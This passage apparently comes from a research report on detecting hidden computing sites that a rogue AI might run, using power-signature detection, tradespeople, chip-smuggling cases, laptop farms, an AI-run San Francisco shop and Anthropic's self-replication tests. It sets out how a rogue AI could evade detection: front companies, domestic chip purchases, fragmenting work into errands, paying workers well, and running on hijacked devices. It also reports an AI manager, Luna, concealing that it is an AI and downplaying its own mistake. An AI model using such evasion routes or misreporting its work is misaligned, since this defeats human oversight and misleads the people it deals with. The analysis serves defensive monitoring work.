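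The later images were more useful because they allowed a check on the developer. In April 2025 the developer reported that the steel structures were complete, but images from that month showed unfinished foundations. Outside observers are therefore good at testing claims about a site they already know, as they were in Memphis, but much worse at finding one.

### Telling AI training from other work

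A site's power draw might reveal what its computers are doing, which no photograph of the outside can. During a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so the site's power draw rises and falls regularly. Chips answering users' requests aren't synchronised in this way.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, built a detector for this rhythm and tested it on simulated power data. When the operator did not disguise the rhythm, the detector caught at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of readings, with false alarms 1% of the time. Only one of eight disguises worked well, and the detector still caught at least 87% of those runs over a full day. In small-scale training, that disguise also took 93% to 267% more computing to reach the same result.

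This method requires installing a meter that reads the site's power draw at least twice a second. A utility's billing meter typically takes a reading every 15 to 60 minutes, which is more than a thousand times too slow. Other machinery with a similar cycle can also set off the detector. The method is meant for a site that inspectors already know about and can access. It would also miss a rogue AI that was only running copies of itself, because it detects only training.

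### Who goes inside a small site

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sensors for vibration, sound or electromagnetic emissions have to be close to a building, so they can confirm a suspicion but can't be used to search a whole country. People who live or work nearby are already close, and some of them have a reason to go inside. They are likely to be the main source of information about data centres too small for satellites to identify.

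Nobody appears to have studied who visits small computing sites, so the table below is a judgement based on what the equipment needs. It assumes an existing commercial building with a mains connection.

| Visitor | 100 H100-equivalents (100 kW) | 1,000 H100-equivalents (1 MW) |
|---|---|---|
| Planning clerk | Usually avoidable | Avoidable only if the building needs little outside work |
| Fire inspector | Often avoidable for years, unless there is an alarm or a complaint | Harder to avoid, especially after building work |
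| Electrician | Needed for installation, but the utility may not have to do anything | Needed, probably together with the utility |
| Cooling engineer | Needed for installation and repairs | Needed regularly |
| Delivery driver | Unavoidable | Unavoidable, with more loads |

Planning clerks are the easiest to avoid, because they mostly deal with new buildings, changes of use and large outdoor equipment. They may not learn much from a big project either. Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, reports in *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* that developers often file under obscure holding companies for as long as they can. Meta, for example, used the name Wildcat LLC. The clerk would see a large building and heavy power use on the plans, but not who was behind them. Cleanview still found more than 500 planned data centres, so secrecy about the owner doesn't necessarily hide the site.

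Fire inspectors see much more because they can insist on going inside. How often they visit depends on local rules and on whether they have a reason to come. In Surrey, British Columbia, the reason was a list of homes with high electricity use. A small commercial unit might go a long time before its first inspection if the occupant paid the bills and the fire alarm never went off.

An electrician has to know how much current the equipment will draw, and can compare that with what the tenant claims to do there. Whether the utility also gets involved depends on the building's existing power supply. In Memphis, according to the Federation of American Scientists' study, a substation next to the site could already supply 8 MW, and a new one had to provide the other 142 MW that xAI first drew from the grid. The existing substation could have powered about 8,000 H100-equivalents. An industrial building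 may therefore come with enough power for a site much larger than a container, and the utility would see only a new customer using the connection.

Cooling engineers may be the best placed of these visitors to notice an unlisted site. A site with 100 H100-equivalents gives off as much heat as fifty electric fan heaters, in a space the size of a shipping container, and the chips have to shut down quickly if the cooling fails. The operator can't put off the repair, and the engineer needs to know how much heat the site produces to choose the right parts. An operator could employ its own technician instead of calling a contractor, as the owners of the Johor mines did with their two outside technicians, but that technician would then know about the site. Manufacturers also sell complete sites of this size in a container with the cooling already fitted, which leaves less work to do on the premises.

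Computers alone would give these visitors little reason for alarm. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide above 0.1 MW, nearly all of them presumably run by ordinary businesses. An engineer who goes inside can tell a computing site from a cold store, which isn't possible from a satellite, but can't tell a rogue AI's servers from a small company's. Malaysia's utility found even smaller sites mainly because their owners were stealing power. If a site pays for its electricity, a visitor would need to notice some other mismatch, such as a tenant who had described the unit as furniture storage.

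A delivery is the only outside visit that a site with its own hardware can't avoid, even if everyone who works there is an employee. A typical H100 server holds eight chips and weighs about 130 kg, so 100 chips would come in 13 servers weighing about 1.7 tonnes in total, which one lorry could carry in a single trip. Servers for 1,000 chips would weigh about 16 tonnes, not counting racks and cooling. The driver would see heavy boxes and an address and would probably soon forget both, but the company that sold the servers would know what was in the boxes.

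## Hardware purchases and shipping: smuggled AI chips

A company that sells AI servers may not know who will use them. The best evidence on how well sellers and shippers check their customers comes from criminal cases against people accused of smuggling Nvidia chips to China. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, so smugglers need a front company, a cover story and other firms to handle the goods. A rogue AI buying its own hardware would need much the same. US prosecutors have brought at least five of these cases against 14 people, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026), and court documents describe some of them in detail.

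### A $170 million order that fell through

In October 2023 Tommy Shad English ordered 750 servers for about $170 million from a hardware company in California, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* (2026). He said he was buying for a company in Thailand and signed a certificate stating that the servers were not going to China. Prosecutors allege that he and two associates, Stanley Yi Zheng and Matthew Kelly, planned to send them on to China and used the names of Thai companies to hide this. Six hundred of the servers contained chips that needed a licence for export to China, which would be 4,800 chips at the usual eight per server.

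In January 2024, English paid more than $20 million and asked the seller to add Zheng and Kelly to an email thread about a compliance review. The seller replied that Zheng's company was based in China and that it was "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was on the list. In February, the chipmaker tried and failed to verify the Thai customer. The sale fell through, so no shipper handled the goods. In April, English ordered 500 servers for a second Thai company, but that deal failed too.

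An Nvidia spokesperson told The Daily Signal that the case shows the company's checks work well. They did work here, but the seller had already taken a large deposit, and it became suspicious because the buyers themselves copied in a Chinese company. Nvidia's attempt to verify the customer is more encouraging, since it could have caught a buyer who didn't make that mistake. The arrests came in March 2026, more than two years later.

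### Pallets in a New Jersey warehouse

Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling H100 and H200 chips. The Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025) puts the value of what they exported or tried to export between October 2024 and May 2025 at $160 million or more. CyberScoop's *As White House moves to send AI chips to China* gives the quantity as more than 7,000 chips, or about $23,000 each. Running together, the chips would draw around 7 MW, less than any data centre that Clymer's program found in satellite images.

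Hsu claimed to be supplying customers in the United States, Malaysia and Thailand, but the chips went to China and Hong Kong, some through Singapore and Malaysia. More than $50 million of his funding came from China. A US attorney, quoted by KEDT (2025), called Hao Global a shell company with "virtually no assets or resources". Fox (2025), a Commerce Department agent, writes in *Criminal Complaint* that a Houston company bought at least $60 million of chips from one large American technology firm. He doesn't name the buyer, but the dates and other details match Hao Global. If it was the same company, the seller either didn't learn that its customer had almost no assets or knew and sold to it anyway.

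Covering Katy reports that in February 2025 agents stopped a shipment of 32 chips in Atlanta and found that the shipping information was wrong. This is the earliest known intervention.

Three months later, agents interviewed a representative of a logistics firm that stored and moved freight for a client in China. The client's orders listed the number, weight and size of the pallets but not their contents, which the paperwork would normally include. When a shipment arrived, the client sent "engineers" to inspect it. The representative had watched at least one inspection, seen that the goods were marked "Nvidia", and taken photographs.

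The representative also told the agents that 14 pallets were in a New Jersey warehouse and another 26 were on the way. An undercover agent went to the warehouse and found two men covering the Nvidia labels with those of a made-up brand. The Commerce Department detained equipment worth about $30.3 million, including 728 H200 chips on 91 boards.

The logistics firm's representative was an excellent witness but probably didn't raise the alarm, because the investigation was already under way. The same is true of an employee at a Virginia IT company, who agreed to help after agents approached him. He told the agents about 85 older chips in the company's office, which they followed to another New Jersey warehouse. The staff there said they handled only imports, yet the pallet was awaiting export. Their head office had told them only that a customer needed temporary storage.

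A New York shipping company had been exporting "adapters" to Canada for a firm with an address in Colorado. When agents visited the address, they found a co-working space where nobody knew of the firm. Two men charged in the wider case, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, have pleaded not guilty, according to The Wire China.

### When the seller's own people are involved

The largest case concerns Supermicro, an American server maker. In March 2026 prosecutors charged its co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, its Taiwan general manager Ruei-Tsang Chang and a contractor named Ting-Wei Sun. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2026), a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use. Many went from the United States through Supermicro's premises in Taiwan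 to the buyer, which had a logistics firm repack them and send them to China.

The servers in English's order were priced at about $227,000 each. At that price, $2.5 billion would buy 11,000 servers, containing 88,000 chips in total. Some of the Supermicro machines had newer and more expensive chips, so the true number was probably lower, but it would still fall within Barnett's range of 10,000 to 100,000 chips for training a frontier model.

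*How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) recounts that Supermicro's compliance team became suspicious and, as the orders grew, put shipments on hold and began audits. Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang worked to get the holds lifted, and that Chang helped produce false leases to suggest that the buyer had enough data-centre space.

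In August 2025 an audit counted 2,107 units in three warehouses. Prosecutors allege that these were non-working replicas and that the real servers had already gone to China. *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers to China* (Gerut, 2026) reports that they also allege the company's compliance worker was away during the audit, at entertainment the buyer paid for. Even if the servers had been real, storing them should have raised suspicion. AI chips lose value quickly and earn nothing in storage, so it is strange for a customer to keep ordering more while thousands of servers sit in warehouses. Visiting the data centre where the servers were supposed to run would have been a better test than counting them.

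Sun had said that staging the replicas would take about 100 people, including forklift operators, but nothing made public indicates that any worker reported the fakes. Surveillance cameras recorded the preparations for a later Commerce Department inspection in December 2025. Prosecutors have not disclosed what first exposed the scheme.

The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that Sun has since pleaded guilty to four counts. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang is still at large. The company faces no charges. A board inquiry found no evidence that its current senior managers knew of the scheme, according to Asianet Newsable's *SMCI Clears Senior Management In Export Control Investigation*. But the company dismissed or disciplined staff in sales, technical support and business development.

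### What sellers and shippers see, and what they must check

| Observer | What they can see | What US export law requires |
|---|---|---|
| Seller | The buyer's name and address, the size of the order, who pays | A licence to export controlled chips to China, and no sale if the seller knows that an illegal export will follow |
| Freight forwarder | The declared contents, weight, value and destination | A truthful declaration for any export worth $2,500 or more, if the forwarder files for the exporter |
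| Warehouse staff | Boxes, labels, visitors, repacking | No declaration of their own, but they must not knowingly help with an illegal export |

Sellers have the best chance of spotting a front company because they can compare the buyer with the order. In a case in Tampa, Florida, prosecutors allege that the buyer was Janford Realtor, a company that had never completed a property deal. A freight forwarder mostly sees what the exporter wrote on the forms. Warehouse staff may see the goods, but they know little about the buyer and often can't tell one circuit board from another.

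Most of these duties depend on what a firm knows, so it has some reason not to ask. It also loses money by turning a customer away. Supermicro's buyer in Southeast Asia brought in $99.7 million in the 2024 financial year, making it the company's 11th-largest customer. Supermicro's fines and settlements came to about $455,000 when US authorities penalised it in 2006 for equipment that had reached Iran.

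The people who win an order and the people who can block it also work for the same company, and a co-founder outranks a compliance officer. The problem extends beyond Supermicro. ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026) reports that Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people in August 2026, including one from Nvidia and two from Supermicro. Money isn't always enough, since English couldn't complete his purchase even with $170 million on offer. But a rogue AI with plenty of money would have something to offer anyone inclined to overlook a suspicious order.

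### AI servers, gaming cards and second-hand parts

The checks are strongest on new AI servers because so few companies make the parts. Koopmanschap and Barten note that one Taiwanese firm, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors, and that only three firms make the fast memory used with them. Nvidia can therefore pressure the server makers it supplies. In mid-2026 it was reportedly tightening its checks on server buyers (Chen, 2026, *Supermicro smuggling probes reportedly push Nvidia to tighten AI server checks further*).

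Gaming cards use similar technology, but thousands of shops and websites sell them, and sellers have no reason to ask what a customer will do with one. Their main drawback for an AI is limited memory. Nvidia's RTX 5090 gaming card has 32 GB, while each of the H200 chips from the New Jersey warehouse has 141 GB. A board of eight H200s has 1,128 GB, barely enough for the one-terabyte weights of the largest open models. The same model would need more than thirty RTX 5090s, and it would run more slowly because the gaming cards exchange data more slowly. Smaller models need only one or two cards, and even an order for thirty would look normal from a business that builds gaming computers.

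Second-hand AI chips avoid the memory problem and many of the checks. An Nvidia spokesperson, quoted by Newsio (2025), said that resales are subject to "strict scrutiny and review", but also that millions of controlled chips are in use at businesses, homes and schools. Nvidia probably could not scrutinise every private sale among so many owners. Older chips are also cheaper. Agents valued the single pallet of 85 chips from the Virginia office at $663,000, or $7,800 per chip, about a third of what Hsu's chips cost.

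### Transformers, switchgear and chillers

A large site also needs transformers, chillers and switchgear, which distributes current and cuts it off in a fault. Suppliers of this equipment could learn more about a hidden site than the chip seller, who might deliver to a warehouse and never see where the servers end up. Transformers and chillers have to suit a particular building, so their suppliers usually need to know the load, and they often send somebody to install the equipment.

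However, hospitals, supermarkets and many other ordinary customers buy the same products, so an order is suspicious only if it doesn't fit the buyer's stated business. There are also no rules like those for AI chips that would require suppliers to ask buyers questions.

An operator could also avoid some of these purchases by renting a unit with a large electrical connection or buying a ready-made container. No published case appears to have begun with a tip from a supplier of electrical or cooling equipment, though a supplier in another trade has reported a suspicious chemical order.

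### Chips without a known owner

Another approach is to count every AI chip and see which ones are missing. Epoch AI's tally includes 20.2 million chips, 4.5 million of which it didn't trace to an owning company. Koopmanschap and Barten divide these into about 1.1 million attributed to China and nearly 3.4 million belonging to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. They expect researchers could trace many of these too, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for.

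Those figures set only an upper limit on hidden capacity, and the real number of chips in hidden sites could be anywhere from zero to that limit. The remainder consists of chips whose owners researchers can't identify, presumably most often because the owner is a university, a small company or a private cloud firm that doesn't publish its purchases. The chips are also unlikely to be in one place. A million of them would draw about 1,000 MW, more than three times the published figure for xAI's first Memphis site, and a data centre that large would be extremely hard to hide.

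The limit is also uncertain. It relies on the traced chips being with their recorded owners. The Supermicro servers had a buyer on record while they were allegedly on their way to China, so a count based on sales would have assigned them to the wrong company. Epoch AI's count also leaves out gaming cards.

The count is far too coarse to reveal a small site. Hsu's 7,000 chips are less than 0.2% of the 4.5 million, and a container with 100 chips would make no visible difference to the total.

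### Buying chips without crossing a border

Smugglers need false export papers, new labels and a chain of warehouses because they are moving chips into a country where American companies may not freely sell them. Several of the traces in these cases came from that journey, including the shipment in Atlanta, the "adapters" bound for Canada and the export pallet in an import warehouse. A rogue AI could have the chips delivered to a building in the country where it bought them, which would leave no traces of this kind.

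An AI's front company in Texas could also truthfully tell sellers that its chips were for an American customer, which is the point that matters most to export officials and the one smugglers lied about. Recent rules don't close this gap. In November 2026 the Commerce Department announced that exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would need licences, with an exception for buyers headquartered in the United States. The checks exist because of a dispute with China and could weaken if it eases. On the day prosecutors announced Hsu's guilty plea, President Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell H200s to China.

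A few smuggling schemes worth many millions of dollars are also a poor guide to how often a seller would question a small order. Smugglers make more money by buying in bulk, whereas 100 H100s would cost about $2.3 million at Hsu's average price, an ordinary purchase for a technology company. The schemes may not even be typical of smuggling, because prosecutors know only about those that somebody found. Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security, whose report CyberScoop cites, considers the smuggling of advanced chips widespread and the agency that polices it badly underfunded.

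If an AI bought chips legally, the seller would still have a name, a payment record and a delivery address. The AI would also need someone to sign for the boxes and perhaps to take a call from a salesperson with questions about the company. It wouldn't need that person if it rented servers instead.

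## Hired people: shops run by AI and North Korean laptop farms

AI agents have already hired people to do physical work for them. The most thoroughly reported example is Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco that opened on 1 April 2026 with an agent called Luna as its manager. Andon Labs, a start-up that tests how AI agents behave in real businesses, owns the shop and has publicised it widely, so Luna is not a rogue AI. But many of the people Luna contacted didn't know at first that they were dealing with an AI, and their reactions are some of the only direct evidence of what a worker hired by a rogue AI would notice.

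North Korean IT workers are a useful comparison because they also hired people, but did have something to hide. They were overseas and needed somebody with an American address, so they paid Americans to keep computers at home for them.

### What Luna did and what people did for it

The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) reports that Andon Labs gave Luna a corporate credit card, internet access and a $100,000 budget, and told it to open a shop, choose the stock and hire staff. According to blooloop's *Andon Market*, Luna also had a phone number, an email address and a view through the security cameras. Luna ran at first on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and by August on Claude Opus 4.8.

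Luna found painters on Yelp, a review site for local businesses. It sent an enquiry, explained the job over the phone and paid them when they finished. It also found a contractor to build the furniture and put up the shelves. The tradespeople probably saw nothing strange in this, since customers often book a painter by phone.

*This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent* (Leib, 2026) reports that Luna, the shop's AI agent, advertised on Indeed and other job sites and invited 20 candidates to a phone interview. It sometimes offered people the job after about three minutes. It rejected some candidates with computer-science backgrounds because they had never worked in retail, although the founders had expected them to fit in well. The founders say they watched the hiring and didn't intervene.

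People did intervene at other steps, mostly the ones that create legal obligations.

| Step | Who did it | Who could have asked questions |
|---|---|---|
| Signing a three-year lease | The two founders | The landlord |
| Providing the money | Andon Labs | The bank |
| Advertising the jobs | Luna | The job sites |
| Decorating and furnishing | Tradespeople whom Luna hired | The tradespeople |
| Interviewing | Luna | Applicants |
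| Employing the staff and guaranteeing their pay | Andon Labs | Tax and labour authorities |

A rogue AI would need a front company or a willing person to sign the lease and the employment contracts. An outsider would expect to deal with a human at those points, but very little contact may be enough. The landlord near Kuantan whose house became a Bitcoin mine had met his tenant only once.

AI agents can sometimes handle official paperwork without a person. Andon Labs also has a café in Stockholm, where an agent called Mona handles the permit filings, according to Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*.

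Luna could also call for help. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, posted in Luna's name about two weeks after the shop opened, says that Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, most without a human. But when a checkout tool broke, Luna had to ask the people it calls "the Board" for help. Before Luna hired anyone, Andon Labs' own team did the physical work in the shop. A rogue AI would have no such team, so it would have to hire strangers earlier and for more jobs.

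### What applicants and suppliers noticed

Luna tended not to mention that it was an AI. Saporiti, in *Andon Market, the shop run by an artificial intelligence*, describes interviews of 5 to 15 minutes in which Luna did most of the talking and said it was an AI only when pressed, for instance by a candidate who asked it to turn its camera on. Andon Labs says that Luna disclosed this when directly asked but "didn't always lead with it". A woman who took one of the jobs told Sources that her interview had gone smoothly until Luna mentioned being an AI towards the end, which she found jarring.

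The lack of video was probably the clearest clue, but a weak one, since human interviewers also phone people or leave their cameras off. It became useful only when a candidate asked about it and Luna told the truth, which a rogue AI might not do.

Some applicants may have turned the job down because of the AI. If Luna interviewed all 20 candidates and offered jobs to half of them, as Saporiti reports, it made about ten offers, but only two or three people went to work there. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, counts two full-time employees. Pirate Wires' *The first human fired by AI* (2026) counts three employees by August, including a part-timer who had been there from the start. The hours or a better offer could explain the refusals just as well. Leib says that only a handful of candidates got offers, in which case there were few refusals to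 explain. There is no sign that anyone complained to a job site or an official.

Luna was equally reluctant to tell suppliers, including the caterers for the opening, that it was an AI, according to Saporiti. It did identify itself as one in a press release to the local media, presumably because a shop with an AI manager would attract coverage. Later suppliers knew they were dealing with an AI and didn't seem to mind. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reports that a local artist, Melissa Ayr, filled out forms and negotiated directly with Luna over which of her pieces the shop would display and on what terms.

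Another of Andon Labs' agents, Bengt, provides a cleaner test because it didn't tell the worker that it was an AI or that it was watching him through a camera. *Towards a happy future with AI employers*, the company's account of the episode, describes how Bengt went online to find someone to assemble a gym at its office. It phoned the man with instructions, paid him ten times the minimum wage and left him a good review.

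When Andon Labs called the worker afterwards, he had already guessed that Bengt was an AI because "he sounded like a bot" on the phone. He thought it was funny. The booking had been easy, he was paid quickly, and he had no complaints. It is less clear whether he had also noticed the camera.

This case shows that a worker can recognise an AI employer from a phone call and carry on with the job. It can't show how most people would react, because it is one man's answer to a company that had just paid him very well. Workers may also lose the ability to tell by phone, because synthetic voices keep getting more convincing.

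### What the staff saw once they started work

The staff of Andon Market and the Stockholm café had far more evidence than an applicant does. Luna sends them instructions through Slack, a workplace messaging service, and never comes in. Pena (2026), in *This San Francisco store is run by artificial intelligence*, reports that Luna once failed to schedule anyone for three days and then wrote a series of messages playing the mistake down.

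Mona, an AI running a café in Stockholm, ordered 120 eggs even though the café had no stove. Willison (2026) recounts in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* that when the staff said they couldn't cook the eggs, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, until they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. The baristas put its strangest purchases on a shelf where customers could see them and called it the "Hall of Shame".

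The baristas could treat this as a joke because they knew their manager was an AI. Otherwise they might have blamed the orders on a careless owner who had never worked in a kitchen. A human buyer can also order too many eggs, but suggesting the oven is a stranger mistake and probably a better clue.

Luna also handled a late employee oddly. The worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts, although Luna's own handbook called for a formal warning after three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days. According to The Star, the handbook had "disappeared" from Luna's memory. In August, Luna decided to dismiss the worker, but only after Andon Labs told it to search for the rules and consider whether the worker was right for the job. Even then, it thought a person should tell the worker.

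The remaining staff saw no reason to complain about this sort of management. One of them told Pirate Wires that it was the easiest job he had ever had and called his boss "a damn near non-entity". He was more bothered that the shop wasn't making money.

The shop's lack of business may be the most useful thing he noticed. By 23 April it had sold about $2,000 of goods, while Luna had spent around $15,000 on stock and the rent was about $7,500 a month. New shops often lose money, and Andon Labs never expected a quick profit. But a front company also has little need for customers. Janford Realtor, the alleged chip buyer in Florida, had never completed a property deal. Shop assistants and warehouse staff can see how much business their employer really does, but a landlord who gets the rent on time can't.

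An AI manager may overhear staff who talk about their suspicions at work. During Axios' visit, Luna's touchscreen showed a note that a reporter was in the shop, and a customer realised that Luna had been listening to them. Any employer with microphones could do this, but a human manager rarely has time to listen all day.

Sweden's labour authorities inspected the Stockholm café and it passed, which Lukas Petersson, one of the founders, presents as a notable success. This is weak evidence about whether inspectors would catch a rogue AI, because the café was open about its AI manager and labour inspectors check that staff are safe and fairly treated. An AI that looked after its workers could pass such an inspection whether or not anyone had authorised it.

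### RentAHuman and the small errand

Luna and Bengt had to find workers themselves. RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, is designed to let AI agents hire people. Becher (2026), in *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*, reports that hundreds of thousands of workers are available on the site for tasks such as deliveries and in-person verification. The company says in its profile on the website of Y Combinator, a start-up investor, that people hired through the site have also picked up supplies, taken photographs in shops, organised local events and filmed household chores to train robots.

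The number of registered workers is a poor measure of how many errands AI agents hand out, because a person can register and never get a job. The number of completed, paid tasks would be a much better measure. A human may also be behind many of the requests, since a person can tell an agent to hire someone just as easily as they can post the job themselves. But the registrations show that a great many people are willing to work for an AI, or at least curious enough to sign up.

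Small errands also limit what each worker can find out. Someone who photographs a shelf or collects a box doesn't learn who wants it done or why. If ten people do one errand each, each knows a single unremarkable fact and has no reason to compare notes with the others. The same thing happened in the smuggling cases, where no AI was directing the work. Staff at a New Jersey warehouse received a pallet of 85 AI chips and knew only that a customer needed temporary storage.

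Some physical work is harder to divide up. Anyone who installs servers sees them, and a technician who returns to repair them will gradually learn how many there are, how much power they use and whether anyone else visits. In Johor, one manager ran all four of the Bitcoin premises and must have known almost everything about them. An AI that needed a site looked after for months would probably have to trust someone to a similar degree.

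Using a hiring site also creates a record of the errands. The company that runs the site can see every task an account has posted and where the money came from, so it could recognise a pattern that none of the workers can. But it would have to look for that pattern, and like the companies that sell AI servers, it has a commercial reason not to be too suspicious of its customers.

### How a laptop farm works

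A laptop farm is a home or office where someone keeps other people's work computers running. American companies often mail laptops to their remote employees. North Korea is under US sanctions, so its IT workers apply under stolen identities and have the laptop sent to a host in the United States. The host plugs it in and installs software that lets the worker control it from abroad, so the employee appears to the company to be working from an American address.

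Christina Chapman, who lived in Arizona, ran one of these farms from October 2020 to October 2023. TechNadu's *US Resident Sentenced for Leading $17M North Korean IT Worker Fraud Scheme* reports that the scheme used 68 identities and that a 2023 search of her home found 90 laptops. Prosecutors said she helped the workers get jobs at 309 companies, including a major television network and a car maker, according to The Record's *Arizona woman sentenced to 8.5 years for running North Korean laptop farm*. She also filled in identity forms for the workers.

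Michigan Public's *Arizona woman to serve 8 years for identity theft scheme* (2025) reports that the scheme brought in $17 million. Chapman charged $176,850 for her help (Fortune, 2025), about 1% of the total, or $4,900 a month over three years. She pleaded guilty to wire fraud, money laundering and identity theft, and in July 2025 a judge sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison.

Her scheme was one of the largest of its kind that the Justice Department had charged. The department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* describes another, run by Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang, who also kept laptop farms. Their scheme used the identities of at least 80 Americans, placed workers at more than 100 companies and made more than $5 million.

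The North Korean workers were in much the same position as an AI trying to earn money from remote work. They could do the job from anywhere, but they needed somebody in the right country to receive a parcel and complete the paperwork. Chapman was the kind of "human enabler" that the UK AI Security Institute expected an AI to need for identity checks. The comparison covers only that kind of help, since ninety office laptops would be of little use for running a large AI model.

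### Who could have noticed Chapman's laptops

The physical traces were modest for an operation of this size. If a laptop in light use draws about 30 watts, all 90 together would draw:

- 90 × 30 W = 2.7 kW, or about 1,970 kWh a month if they ran day and night

That is well below the 2,800 kWh a month at which Sacramento's police took an interest in a house. The laptops would give off a little more heat than one electric fan heater, spread over however many rooms she used. Laptop fans are quiet, so neighbors probably heard nothing.

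Couriers had a slightly better chance of noticing something. If each of the 309 companies sent Chapman one laptop, she received about two a week for three years. Two parcels a week is normal for someone who shops online. A regular driver might have noticed that the parcels were all the same shape and came from different companies, but would have had little reason to think about it.

Anyone who went inside would have seen much more. Photographs from the search show shelves of laptops with notes attached, each note naming a company and the identity that went with it. A visitor who read a few of the notes would have known that something was wrong, but one who saw the shelves only from across the room might have thought they belonged to someone who repairs computers.

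No neighbour, courier or visitor appears to have reported Chapman. According to The Record, the FBI discovered that she played an important part in a wider North Korean campaign, so investigators may well have found her by following the workers or the companies that had hired them. The laptops don't seem to have led agents to her house, though they were excellent evidence once agents were inside.

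The companies were paying the workers and reading what they wrote, so they should have been able to notice something. The $17 million from 309 companies averages about $55,000 per company, and the Wang case averages roughly $50,000. The Record describes the jobs as paying six-figure salaries, so on average a worker collected no more than about half a year's pay from each company. Some may have lost their jobs because a manager became suspicious. Others may have done poor work because they held several jobs at once, since Chapman's scheme had four or five companies for each identity. Some contracts may also have been temporary.

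Whatever the reason those jobs ended, the laptop farm kept running. A company that got rid of a bad remote employee had one laptop to recover and no reason to suspect that dozens of others were sitting beside it. Chapman's farm lasted three years, compared with a rough average of six to fourteen months for a Bitcoin mine in Malaysia. It shows that a house full of equipment can go unreported for a long time if it is quiet and the electricity bill is normal, but we can't infer from one very large case how long most laptop farms last.

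### Why a worker might guess right and say nothing

The man who assembled Bengt's gym noticed a trace and interpreted it correctly, but nothing came of it. In Sandwell, police raided a Bitcoin mine that they had mistaken for a cannabis farm. The outcomes differed because growing cannabis is a crime and hiring someone to assemble a gym is not. A worker who suspects that the boss is an AI may have nothing to complain about, even if there is somewhere to complain.

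Many people also worked for employers they never saw long before AI agents started hiring. The gym worker pointed out that gig work is already pretty autonomous, and plenty of remote staff have never met their manager. Nearly all of these employers are human, so the fact that an employer communicates only by message is weak evidence that it is an AI, let alone a rogue one.

Good pay makes people less likely to question the work. Ten times the minimum wage for an afternoon's work is suspicious in itself, but the person who notices is the one being paid. The pay doesn't have to be extravagant. Chapman's fees came to roughly the income from an ordinary full-time job, and she still took a risk that ended in a long prison sentence.

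An employer that seems to be an AI will also become weaker evidence of a rogue AI as more lawful businesses use AI managers. Andon Labs expects this shift whether or not it runs its own experiments. Unlike a rogue AI, Luna has people who are responsible for it. Its staff have contracts with a real company and can speak to the founders. A worker elsewhere could check whose name is on the contract, who would be liable for unpaid wages, and whether anybody has met that person. A front company can supply a name, and an AI might pay someone to pose as the director, but that person would then be another witness.

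How much a hired worker would reveal depends partly on their own involvement in the scheme. Chapman knew more than any neighbour or courier could have, but she couldn't report the scheme without exposing her own crimes. An unwitting worker has no such reason to keep quiet but usually sees only one errand. Both kinds of worker are therefore less reliable safeguards than their access to the site would suggest.

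Former employees may be the most promising witnesses, because they have been inside, no longer depend on the wages, and sometimes have a grievance. Andon Labs itself announced Luna's first dismissal of a worker, so that worker had no secret to reveal. If a rogue AI dismissed someone for being late, that person would know the address, the equipment and the sound of the AI's voice.

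## Computing on other people's machines: hijacked devices and servers

An AI running on hijacked computers wouldn't need to hire anyone to install or repair them, because the owners would do that without knowing the AI was there. For years, criminals have hijacked badly secured cameras, routers and television boxes and controlled them together as a botnet, which can send spam or flood a website with traffic. DoNews' *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？* (2026) ("How terrifying is the 'botnet' Amodei describes?") reports that in March 2026 the US Justice Department, Germany and Canada moved against four botnets that had infected more than three million devices.

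Ordinary malware is small enough to run on almost any device, but an AI model may need more memory than the device has. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic have tested whether a model could run on such devices anyway.

### What Anthropic tested

Zhou and Freeman (2026) conclude in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that small models may be only months away from copying themselves between household devices. Their post, which Anthropic published on 12 October, draws on separate tests of the skills this would take.

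In one test, the researchers bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes, small computers that stream video to a television, for about $55 each. They used the boxes to run a Google model with 26 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026) ("Anthropic warns of AIs able to copy themselves on their own") explains that each box held two of the model's layers. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second. A token, a piece of text, averages about three-quarters of an English word, so the model wrote around 18 words a minute and would have taken nearly half an hour to write a 500-word page.

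In another test, a small model with 9 billion parameters got an AI running on eight of nine types of hardware it hadn't seen before, from hobbyist boards to data-centre chips. Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* ("Artificial intelligence as a household virus") reports that the model's success rate rose from 45% to between 61% and 84% when each generation passed its notes to the next.

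The spreading test used eight simulated Android devices on Google's cloud. GLM-5.2, a much larger open model, reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*, no other open model in the test could complete the sequence without GLM-5.2's help.

### What the tests did not show

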